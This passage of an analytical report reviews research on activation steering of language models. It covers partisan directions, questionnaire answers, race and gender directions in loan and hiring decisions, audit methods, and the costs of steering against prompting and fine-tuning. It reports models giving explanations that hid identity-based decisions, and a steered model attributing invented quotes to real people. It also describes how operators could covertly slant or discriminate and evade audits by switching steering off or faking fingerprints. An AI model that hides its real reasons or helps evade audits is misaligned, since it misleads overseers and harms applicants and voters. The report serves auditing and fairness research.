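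According to Tam, the difference between 64 percent and 0.945 indicates that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. The difference is partly due to the measures, since accuracy is calculated from a definite label for every tweet and the AUC only from a ranking. The classifier had also been trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples.

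Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much worse direction, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship extends over several dimensions, but noise could also explain it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and Republican tweets average 1 higher on the first and 2 higher on the second. Within each party, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second has a standard deviation of 4, perhaps because it also tracks the topic. If the two vary independently, the difference of means, (1, 2), relies mainly on the noisy second number and separates the parties by 0.62 standard deviations. The best direction, (4, 0.125), relies almost entirely on the first number and separates them by 2.06. With bell-shaped scores, the AUCs would be about 0.67 and 0.93. These are close to what Tam found, even though the higher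 one also comes from a single direction.

This comparison covers only reading the party from an activation. Tam steered with the classifier's vector but did not test whether the difference of means steers better. Im and Li did compare the two for steering, and found that the difference of means worked better on the behaviours they tested.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to examine the direction. Of the ten features with the most weight, five each corresponded to recognizable themes of one party. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 tweets all came from Democrats. A less useful feature responded to heated language from both parties. The direction therefore seems to partly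 reflect the talking points of a particular period, some of which depend on who is in office, so it may need updating as the issues change.

The work ran on a single graphics processor. The final version took more than 50 hours and development took over 1,000, but that time included training 70 autoencoders and classifiers for every layer, which someone who only wanted to steer the model would not need.

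### What "amplifying" means and what it changed

Amplifying has a technical sense in Tam's experiments, where it means steering with the partisan direction. A negative strength pushes the model towards Democratic text and a positive one towards Republican text. Tam calls both "amplification", although a push to the left may cancel a lean to the right that the activation already had. The alternative is ablation, which removes the partisan component. If h is an activation and ω is the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is

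h' = h − (h · ω)ω

The title refers to the broader idea that a chatbot works like a mirror. Tam argues that a model infers a user's politics and gives answers that fit them, which reinforces the user's existing beliefs. The steering experiments make this plausible but do not test it, because Tam set the direction by hand instead of having the model infer it from a user. Neither the steering nor the reinforcement involves spreading a message to more people.

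Tam steered the model left and right on 150 opening phrases about contested issues and describes three kinds of change. In one, the conclusion flipped. After "Medicare for All would", the model steered left wrote about comprehensive coverage for every American, while the model steered right predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". In another, only the style changed. Both versions opposed repealing Obamacare, but the one steered left quoted a Democratic senator and the one steered right cited medical associations.

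Third, the steered model attributed made-up statements to real people, including a Republican congressman's estimate of the tax increase that Medicare for All would require. It did this even at the weakest steering strength Tam tried. Tam considers this the most serious of the three changes because readers find it hard to check a claim that names a plausible source.

The direction also affected answers to some questions with no explicit political content. When asked where to move in the United States, the leftward model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while the rightward model suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Answers about which car to buy and how to power a home showed no clear partisan difference.

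Tam does not report how many of the 150 completions changed as intended, or score how far they moved. One of the five main examples went the wrong way. "Packing" the Supreme Court is an idea associated with Democrats, but the leftward model had Barack Obama call it a "grave threat" to democracy, while the rightward model argued that a court of 13 judges would be constitutional. The examples also don't include completions from the unmodified model. An invented newspaper byline appeared even after ablation, so the model may have invented some details because it tends to continue an opening phrase as if it were a news article.

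Kim and colleagues give a better estimate of the effect's size. They had their three models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues at different steering strengths. Ten people (three Democrats, three Republicans and four independents) rated the slant of a sample of the essays on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average human rating, so the researchers used GPT-4o to rate all the essays.

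The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering therefore worked in all three, but other factors accounted for much of the variation in slant. It was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, including the 2023 strike by American car workers, which suggests that the direction can also slant essays on new topics. Beyond a certain strength, the essays became incoherent.

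### Answers on a questionnaire

Many studies of political steering use the Political Compass Test instead of free text. Answers to its 62 propositions place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the test to seven open-weight models in 14 languages. Larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left, and in nearly all models this lean was among the strongest in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often departed from the pattern. Someone trying to push a model to the right may therefore start from a different point in each language.

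They steered only one of the seven models, the same Llama 3.1 that Tam used, and only in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. For each attention head, they computed the difference between its mean activations on liberal and conservative statements, all in English. They then added these vectors to the heads that best distinguished the two kinds of statement. The vectors moved the model's answers in the intended direction in all five languages. An operator could therefore reuse English material in a language with few labelled political texts, as with the country vectors that Veselovsky and colleagues built from English prompts.

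Gurgurov and colleagues show the shifts only on plots, but they do count irrelevant answers and refusals. In English, these stayed close to zero. In Turkish, the average rose from 0.6 to as high as 32.8 when the model was steered towards liberal answers, and barely changed when it was steered towards conservative ones. In Romanian, even the milder steering towards conservative answers raised the average from 2.9 to about 20 or more. Depending on how the scoring treats missing answers, some of the apparent shift in these two languages could come from questions that the model stopped answering properly.

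Steering a model along a direction unrelated to politics can also change its political answers. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), steered models along directions for emotions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's policy views with the parties' positions. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative emotions moved them to the right. A vector for the contrast between rule-based and outcome-based moral reasoning changed the model's answers to moral dilemmas but not its political answers, so the political shift is not a general effect of steering.

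Yet the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A ranking depends on the sum of many answers, so a few can change without affecting it. Suppose a model agrees with party A on 25 of 38 policies and with party B on 15. If steering moves three answers from A's position to B's, the totals become 22 and 18, and A still comes first. Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that audits should distinguish views on concrete policies from partisan identity. A propagandist would have to make the same distinction, since a persona can change its position on three policies and still favor the same party.

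The emotion result also comes from only one model. A Qwen model gave fixed answers on 89 percent of the Wahl-O-Mat's propositions and a Gemma model on 95 percent, which left little room for any effect. Safety training may produce this kind of resistance. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model whether higher taxes on the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive or negative social impact. When they steered the model toward the political right, the most likely next word in the later-middle layers was "negative". The last two layers replaced it with "subject", the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

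Prompt format affects comparisons between the studies. The essay prompts that Kim and colleagues used contained the words "I believe that", and Tam's phrases called for a verdict on a policy. Both formats leave less room for a neutral reply than a direct question does, so a model that looks easy to steer in one format may be hard to steer in another.

### Measuring and reducing slant

Most of these researchers wanted to detect or reduce political bias. Kim and colleagues used their formulas to score essays word by word as the model wrote them. When the model wrote about immigration, the score moved to the liberal side at a passage about benefits to the country and to the conservative side at a passage about problems. An auditor could use these word-by-word scores to find a slant that an overall rating would miss.

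Tam's classifier was trained on tweets written by people rather than on the model's own output, so an analyst could run any post through a copy of the model and score its partisanship. But sincere partisans would score as high as fake accounts, so a high score is not evidence that a post is inauthentic. Kim and colleagues also warn that people could use such methods to monitor political speech on social media without consent.

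To reduce slant, researchers steer in the opposite direction. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, did this with Mistral and DeepSeek models of about 7 billion parameters, in languages that included English, Urdu and Punjabi. A vector combined from several layers cut measured bias on social issues by about half but on economic issues by less than 5 percent. Vectors for single layers did better on economic issues, with a reduction of up to 30 percent. The main measure counts words from two lists:

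bias = (words from list 1 − words from list 2) / (words from both lists)

For social issues, the first list includes "equality" and "inclusion" and the second includes "traditional" and "heritage". A response with three words from the first list and one from the second scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. A one-sided response that contains none of the listed words scores zero and counts as neutral, and "I reject equality" counts as progressive. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may miss subtle bias.

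In a follow-up, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, extended the measurement to 50 countries and 33 languages. They align the activations of each language with those of English, so that one vector can serve for all of them. They also weaken the correction when the model is uncertain:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − u)

The value u measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. If there were only two words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, u would be 0.47 and the correction would have 53 percent of its maximum strength. If the two were equally likely, u would be 1 and there would be no correction. After steering, the average stance in most languages was close to neutral. But the method assumes that a confident model is biased, and using English as the reference may introduce the model's English-language bias into other languages.

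The same vector increases slant if its sign is reversed, so a published tool for neutrality can also be used for propaganda. Propaganda is probably easier, because any text that clearly favors the intended side will do, while neutrality requires finding a midpoint that varies with issue and language. In Tam's examples, steering left or right mostly had the expected effect, but ablating the partisan component often left a lean. After ablation, for example, "Medicare for All would" continued with "be a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the remaining bias may be spread throughout the weights, occupy other directions, or re-emerge in later layers.

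Kim and colleagues name AI product providers and other malicious actors as possible abusers. A company that steers its own chatbot does not need a fake account or a convincing persona, because people already ask the chatbot questions. Gurgurov and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that promote an ideology without their users' knowledge.

### Text that partisans accept as their own

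None of these studies asked partisans whether a steered text could have come from their own side. The table shows what each one measured instead.

| Study | What the model produced | Who or what judged it | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Short essays | Ten people and GPT-4o | Slant of free text |
| Tam | Completed phrases | Tam's own reading | Slant of free text, by example |
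| Gurgurov and colleagues | Forced choices | The test's scoring | Questionnaire answers |
| Hollbeck and colleagues | Answers on German policies | Match with policy positions and parties | Questionnaire answers |
| Hu and colleagues | Likely next words and short replies | The researchers' inspection | Stance, by example |
| Nadeem and colleagues (2025) | Replies to questionnaire statements | Word lists, a stance classifier and a fluency formula | Slant and fluency of short replies |
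| Nadeem and colleagues (2026) | Agreement or disagreement, with reasons | A stance classifier and a quality formula | Questionnaire stance |

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing whether a text passes as authentic, since six of their ten raters belonged to a party. But the raters judged how liberal or conservative an essay was, and a crude caricature of a conservative can score as very conservative. A text that passes as authentic could also get a moderate score, because many real partisans write moderately or disagree with their party on some issues.

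A single left–right axis makes it hard to imitate people who mix left-wing and right-wing views. Hu and colleagues point out that France's National Front, commonly described as far right, supported left-leaning economic policies. Steering a model generally to the right could give a fake supporter of that party the wrong views on the economy. To avoid this, they built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open-weight models. Simple classifiers based on these directions identified the leaning of new statements with average accuracies of 92 to 96 percent.

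The directions were not fully distinct in every layer. In an early layer of a Llama model, the direction for economic equality (classed as left-wing) had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for state authority (classed as right-wing). In a late layer, the correlation was −0.17. Separate directions might give a persona a more believable mix of views, but Hu and colleagues tested them mainly as detectors and did not try to write a persona with them.

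The training text is another obstacle to authenticity. Tam's direction comes from elected politicians' tweets, which attack the other party's record and promote bills. A supporter in a local Facebook group probably writes about the same issues differently. Tam's model also tended to support its claims with quotations from politicians and think tanks, which suits a fake news article better than a post by a fake local supporter. Such an article needs readers to trust its source more than to see its author as one of their own. Existing directions may therefore be closer to usable for fake news, though the articles might not change anyone's vote.

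## Race and gender directions in credit and hiring decisions

A model that screens mortgage applications or résumés may output only one letter or word, so a steered answer doesn't have to sound authentic, as propaganda does. Most researchers who steer such decisions want to know whether a model that looks fair in tests still holds information about race and gender that could affect its answers. A lender or employer who wanted to discriminate secretly could use the same steering vectors.

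### Equal approval rates, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications and had the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answer A to approve or B to deny. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one carried a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending them identical résumés under different names.

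Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the White-name files and 27.13 percent of the Black-name files. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. It approved the White-name file in 12 of them and the Black-name file in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At each layer they subtracted the average White-name activation from the average Black-name one to get a vector, μ. Its length rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal as it processes the prompt and suppresses it just before answering. But activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, and the vector was about 1 percent of the size of a typical activation in both a middle layer and a late one.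 Between those layers, then, the difference grew roughly in proportion to the activations themselves.

A model can contain such a difference without its decisions changing, because each decision depends only on the margin between the score for A and the score for B. Suppose a file has a margin of 2 in favour of approval, and changing the name from White to Black lowers it by 0.06. The model approves the file under either name. The name changes the outcome only for files with a margin between 0 and 0.06, and there may be too few of these to notice.

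### Flip rates and the asymmetry

To find out whether the vector could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations of individual applications, or subtracted it. Adding μ moves a file towards the average Black-name activation, and subtracting it moves the file towards the average White-name one. They measured the effect by the flip rate:

flip rate = decisions that change / applications steered

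If steering turned 24 of 32 approvals into denials, for example, the flip rate would be 75 percent.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran this test on 100 of the pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 White-name files and 31 Black-name files. When they steered the 32 approved White-name files towards the Black average in the middle layers, almost all became denials at the highest strength. Steering in early or late layers had little effect. Far fewer decisions changed when they steered denied Black-name files towards the White average. They call this asymmetry a directional bias that tests of outputs alone would miss.

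The asymmetry did not hold across models. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the decisions on Black-name files were the easier ones to flip. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering reduced the combined probability of the letters A and B to less than half, so the model was no longer properly answering the question.

Even in Gemma, the asymmetry may have little to do with race. Turning a White-name approval into a denial differs from turning a Black-name denial into an approval in the starting decision, as well as in the name and steering direction. Gemma denied almost three quarters of all files, and many of those denials probably had wide margins because of poor credit scores, which would make them hard to reverse under any name. A cleaner comparison is with approved Black-name files steered towards the White average. Tripathy and Buckmann included this condition and describe the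 effect of reversing both group and direction as much weaker, but they show the flip rates only in graphs. The main test had 32 files, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points.

A high flip rate is also weak evidence of how much race matters in the model's ordinary decisions, because the researchers multiplied the vector by as much as 40. In the earlier example, a name that lowers the margin by 0.06 would not reverse an approval with a margin of 2, but 40 times that effect is 2.4, which would. The experiment shows what someone with access to the activations could make the model do.

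As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, so it is unlikely that just any change of name would have the same effect. However, the same-race vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the model's activations less. Random vectors of equal length would have been a stricter control. Vector length also complicates another result. Vectors from late layers, inserted into a middle layer, flipped all 32 approvals with a smaller multiplier than the middle layer's own vector needed, but the late vectors are longer, so a smaller multiplier can still mean a larger change to the activations.

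### Hiring gaps that return with realistic context

The mortgage files were short lists of facts, and a model that treats applicants equally in such a test may not do so in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real IT résumés under different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models they tested.

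The gaps returned when the prompt also named a company and its location and quoted from its public careers page. In Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. They consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page made little difference.

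Asking for a short explanation removed the racial gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only exceptional candidates. The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. In one comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams", citing 20 years of experience, and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker", citing its dated format and his lack of experience at modern technology companies. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which the model's decision depended on the candidate's identity and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

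Bias in favour of women and Black candidates appears to be common in language models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 percent more often than identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than identical White ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than non-disabled ones. Versions without that training showed much smaller effects. In past experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than White applicants. An employer who wanted to use a model to exclude Black applicants would therefore usually have to overcome the model's tendency to favour them.

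### Removing a bias direction

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing activations instead of prompts. They computed a direction for race and another for gender from a separate set of artificial scenarios, and scaled each to length 1. If u is such a direction, h · u is the component of an activation h along it. Ablation, h − (h · u)u, removes that component, as Tam did with the partisan one. In early trials this worked for Mistral and for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but it badly impaired the Gemma 3 models, which stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a gentler version that moves the component to b, the midpoint between the averages of the two groups:

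h' = h − (h · u − b)u

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and let the two groups' average components be 12 and 8, so the midpoint b is 10. An applicant with the activation (12, 6) has a component of 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 12. Removing this component entirely gives (12, 6) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, −3.6). Moving it to the midpoint gives (12, 6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (10.8, 4.4). Either way, all applicants end up with the same component along u, so it no longer distinguishes them. But complete removal moves this activation by 12 units, while the midpoint version moves it by only 2 and is therefore less likely to push the model into a state that did not occur in training.

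The midpoint version reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced a racial gap that appeared when résumés had no names and suggested the candidate's race only through a college affiliation, such as with Morehouse, a historically Black college. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2, 1.1 in the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 in the smaller one.

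The correction also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With simple prompts the acceptance rate moved by at most 1.8 points, but with realistic prompts it fell from 39.7 to 32.9 percent in Mistral and rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent in the smaller Gemma 3. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain all of Gemma's 13.5-point rise. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, and the correction had raised every group to the rate of the most favoured one, the average would have risen by only about 12 points. The intervention probably also made Gemma more likely to accept candidates regardless of race or gender.

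### Limits of control over race cues

A single race direction may capture only part of the information about race that a model uses. When Tripathy and Buckmann searched Gemma's activations with sparse autoencoders, they found no feature that clearly represented race, although their race vector could flip decisions. They suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

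In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each add a fixed vector to the activation when active. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the neurons associated with race responded to a mixture of group names, countries, languages, surnames and stereotypes. The mixture differed from model to model, so a map of one model's neurons would not work for another.

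To test whether these neurons influence answers, Hu, Li and Gao gave the models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country of origin and asked for the patient's race. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and magnified the contribution of the neurons linked to the wrong answer. At the mildest setting, this corrected all the targeted errors in Qwen, about 80 percent in Llama and 75 percent in Mistral. At the strongest setting, 63 percent of Qwen's answers counted as "Unknown". In Mistral, stronger settings increasingly changed the wrong answer for White patients from Black to Asian.

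Neurons linked to explicit racial terms had more influence than those linked to indirect cues such as country names, even in Llama, where the indirect group was more active. The results suggest that someone who used such neurons to disadvantage one group could also affect another group by mistake, or get unusable answers. However, the samples for Qwen and Mistral were small (the models had made 36 and 21 errors in all), and guessing a patient's race is a different task from judging a loan.

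### Discriminating by steering, instruction or rule

Steering every application in the same way would probably not create much of a gap between groups. Adding μ to all of them, for example, would tend to lower approvals for everyone. To discriminate this way, a lender would have to steer only some applicants, which requires software that first sorts them by name or some other clue, and that software could also reject them directly. A lender could avoid the sorting by enlarging the racial difference already present in each activation, the reverse of the correction by Karvonen and Marks, but neither they nor Tripathy and Buckmann tested this.

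An operator who has chosen whom to disadvantage can do so with a vector that has nothing to do with race. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction from sentences in which users described themselves as experts or novices. In a small Gemma model, steering résumés towards "expert" raised the hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and steering them towards "novice" lowered it to 24.8 percent. In a Llama model, steering towards "novice" lowered the rate from 95.3 to 41.2 percent. An employer who applied such a vector only to older applicants would be discriminating by age, even though the vector contained no direct reference to age.

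A typed instruction is simpler than using a direction. Gemma refused an explicit request to deny Black applicants, although suppressing a model's refusals can expose such biases. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for wording that would produce the same result without openly requesting it. In the most effective of four runs, Gemma approved 37.6 percent of files with White names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. In the least effective run, the rates were 19.6 and 17.8 percent. They also produced a consistent bias by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters on 500 training pairs, for less than a dollar of computing.

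Ordinary business language can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates whose race or gender the prompt stated. Advertisements that stressed tradition, polish and cultural fit lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effect was between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means no overlap. Competitive, dominant wording lowered women's scores. An employer could use such wording to bias a model's recommendations without access to its activations, and could defend the advertisement as a normal description of the workplace.

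In the best-known American case of alleged discrimination by hiring software, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of automatically rejecting women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to K-12 Dive, the agency counted more than 200 rejected applicants, and the company agreed to pay $365,000 while denying the allegations. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called this the agency's first settlement over AI discrimination in hiring, but the case involved no language model, and the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only a rule based on date of birth.

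Discrimination therefore does not require steering. Steering could mainly help conceal it, because the steering vector would not appear in the prompt or the model file. But the vector and the code that applies it must still be somewhere in the running system, so an investigator who can search the whole system could find them, just as they could find a rule about birth dates.

### What an audit of outputs would catch

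An auditor who submits matched applications can detect a gap without knowing what causes it. iTutorGroup's alleged rule came to light this way, when an applicant the system had rejected reapplied about a day later with the same details but a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues on similar grounds that auditors should at least have black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, because the method works whatever happens inside the system.

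The four-fifths rule, a common American yardstick, treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the majority group's as initial evidence of unfair impact. In Tripathy and Buckmann's most effective prompt experiment, the ratio was 10.0 / 37.6, or 27 percent, which is below the threshold. In the least effective, it was 17.8 / 19.6, or 91 percent, which would pass. An operator satisfied with putting a group at a small disadvantage could stay within the rule, with or without steering.

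Deliberate discrimination is harder to detect if the operator can recognize the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how many answers a company would have to falsify to pass:

minimum changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

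In an audit with 200 applications from each group, hiding one percentage point of excess gap requires changing only two answers, and hiding 20 points requires changing 40.

The auditor can catch some of these changes by including applications whose normal outcome is already known, for example because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If m of n answers are false and the company cannot recognize the k known cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is roughly

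1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If an auditor has 20 known cases among 400, the chance of catching the company is about 10 percent when it falsifies two answers and 88 percent when it falsifies 40. To improve these odds, Godinot and colleagues propose requiring the company to answer a much larger set of applications and using cryptography to hide which ones count. The company must then falsify many more answers to be reasonably sure of passing.

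An operator could evade an announced audit by switching steering off while the audit runs, though a rule or a prompt is almost as easy to switch off. An auditor can counter all of these tactics by sending matched applications through the ordinary channel, without notice, and comparing the results with those of the official audit.

### What access would show the cause

An auditor needs more than a system's outputs to establish how it discriminates. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access from white-box access, which covers weights and activations, and outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation and deployment details. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can download the original weights independently and rerun past decisions on them. The table shows what each check would reveal if the operator had kept honest records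 of applications, prompts and decisions.

| Method of discrimination | Reading the prompt | Comparing the model file with the original | Replaying decisions on a clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the surrounding software | Nothing | Nothing | Decisions differ |
| Instruction in the prompt | The instruction, if its wording is explicit | Nothing | Nothing, because the copy follows the same prompt |
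| Fine-tuning | Nothing | Altered weights | Decisions differ |
| Steering | Nothing | Nothing | Decisions differ |

An auditor who can replay decisions may detect steering more easily than a carefully worded prompt. Replay is already practical for open models. *DiFR* (2025) describes sending a hosted model queries with the randomness turned off and comparing its output with that of a trusted copy. This check would suit one-letter loan decisions, although hardware differences could change a few borderline answers.

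Other methods check the model's activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company stores a compact fingerprint of the largest activation values, and a checker compares it with values recomputed on a clean copy of the model. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar comparison for blocks of layers, run in protected hardware. Steering changes activations, so these methods should in principle detect it. But a dishonest operator could produce the fingerprint from an unsteered run and send the steered decision, so the checker would have to verify the decision as well.

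Fingerprints depend on the company's cooperation. A customer could run only one of the defences reviewed in *From Models to Services* (2026) without help. It is a statistical comparison of many answers from the service with many from the original weights. A rejected borrower has only one decision and usually doesn't know which model the lender used. In practice, a regulator would have to demand the records, but Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) says the current US administration is trying to dismantle fair lending rules.

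Tripathy and Buckmann recommend "dual-layer" audits, which test a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. Such a test could show that a model is easy to push towards biased decisions, but not that a particular lender had pushed it that way, because an honest lender and a dishonest one may have downloaded the same model file. To detect that, an auditor would have to inspect the lender's system while it processes real applications, including any code that changes the model's activations.

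## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who can steer a model has its weights, so they can also prompt and fine-tune it. Steering gives a propagandist or a dishonest lender something new only if it takes fewer resources than the other two methods or works better. Which method works better can depend on the task. Country vectors worked better than a one-sentence prompt for stories but worse on multiple-choice questions.

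### Data, computing time and hosting

Prompting needs only a description of the desired text, perhaps with a few examples, while a steering vector needs a small set of contrasting examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used 200 examples for each of 50 behaviours, combining ten prompts (five for the behaviour and five against it) with 20 questions.

Fine-tuning can work with amounts of data similar to those used for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 pairs of responses per concept to compare steering methods with fine-tuning methods, including LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. With only a few examples, difference-of-means steering kept a larger share of its full effect than LoRA did.

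*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) gives the best published figure for steering's computing time. Its software builds a vector automatically from a model's right and wrong answers to a set of questions, and a run with 4,000 questions took 103 seconds on average. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which takes hours or days, but training a small adapter is a closer alternative to steering.

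In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) provide a rough upper limit on fine-tuning time. They trained an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,014 truthful arguments about harmless topics. All their experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and the longest runs took up to four hours. That is about 140 times as long as Cui and Chen's 103 seconds, but the true ratio is probably much smaller, because Cui and Chen had faster processors and the four hours may include testing as well as training.

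| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A description, perhaps with examples | Tens to hundreds of contrasting examples | Tens to thousands of example answers |
| Computing time before use | None | Minutes | Up to a few hours |
| Skill | Clear writing | Programming, and testing where and how strongly to steer | Programming, and testing how long to train |
| Hosting | Any model, including closed ones | A model whose activations the user can change | A downloaded model, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
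| Switching audience | Change the text | Load another vector | Load another adapter |

Cui and Chen put a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter model at under 10 kilobytes and an adapter at about 50 megabytes. For 100 audiences, that is under 1 megabyte of vectors or about 5 gigabytes of adapters. Either fits on an ordinary phone, so storage would rarely affect which method someone chooses.

Cui and Chen also mention that users can often trick a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions, whereas a steering vector is not text that the model could repeat. This advantage over prompting might help someone who runs fake accounts, although Cui and Chen did not test it. Fine-tuning shares the advantage, since a fine-tuned model needs no hidden instructions either.

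### Cost as the number of audiences grows

The cost of adapting a model to several audiences has two parts:

cost = fixed cost + number of audiences × cost per audience

The table uses the hypothetical example of a museum that already runs an open-weight model and wants it to describe the collection differently for 20 groups of visitors. Only the computing times come from published work. The hours of labour, the wage of $40 an hour and the processor rental of $2 an hour are assumptions.

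| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost: setting up software (assumed 0, 10 and 10 hours) | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Labour per audience: writing, collecting examples, checking (assumed 0.5, 2 and 2 hours) | $20 | $80 | $80 |
| Computing per audience (none, 103 seconds and 4 hours) | $0 | $0.06 | $8 |
| Total for 20 audiences | $400 | $2,001 | $2,160 |

Steering costs $159 (7 percent) less than fine-tuning. The large difference in computing time has little effect on the total because nearly all of the cost is labour.

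If steering has the higher fixed cost and the lower cost per audience, it becomes cheaper than fine-tuning once

number of audiences > (fixed cost of steering − fixed cost of fine-tuning) / (cost per audience of fine-tuning − cost per audience of steering)

Suppose the software for steering is less familiar and takes five more hours to set up, adding $200. Steering saves $7.94 per audience compared with fine-tuning, so it is cheaper overall from the 26th audience on. If training an adapter took half an hour instead of four hours, the saving would shrink to $0.94 and steering would need 213 audiences to become cheaper. If training took four hours but fine-tuning also required half an hour more labour per audience than steering, eight audiences would be enough. Steering is therefore most likely to cost less than fine-tuning when there are many audiences and good training answers are hard to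 collect.

Under these assumptions, prompting is cheaper than steering and fine-tuning for any number of audiences. Steering could recover some of the difference during use, because a prompted model has to process the prompt again for every response. Assuming the prompt adds 500 tokens and processing a million tokens costs $0.10, prompting adds $0.00005 to the cost of each response. Steering would need about 1.2 million responses per audience to make up the extra $60 of preparation, and more once the software is counted.

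Even if steering takes much less effort than fine-tuning, it adds little capability when a prompt already produces the same text. Steering takes more effort than prompting, so it is worth using only if it produces better results.

### Unprompted persuasion

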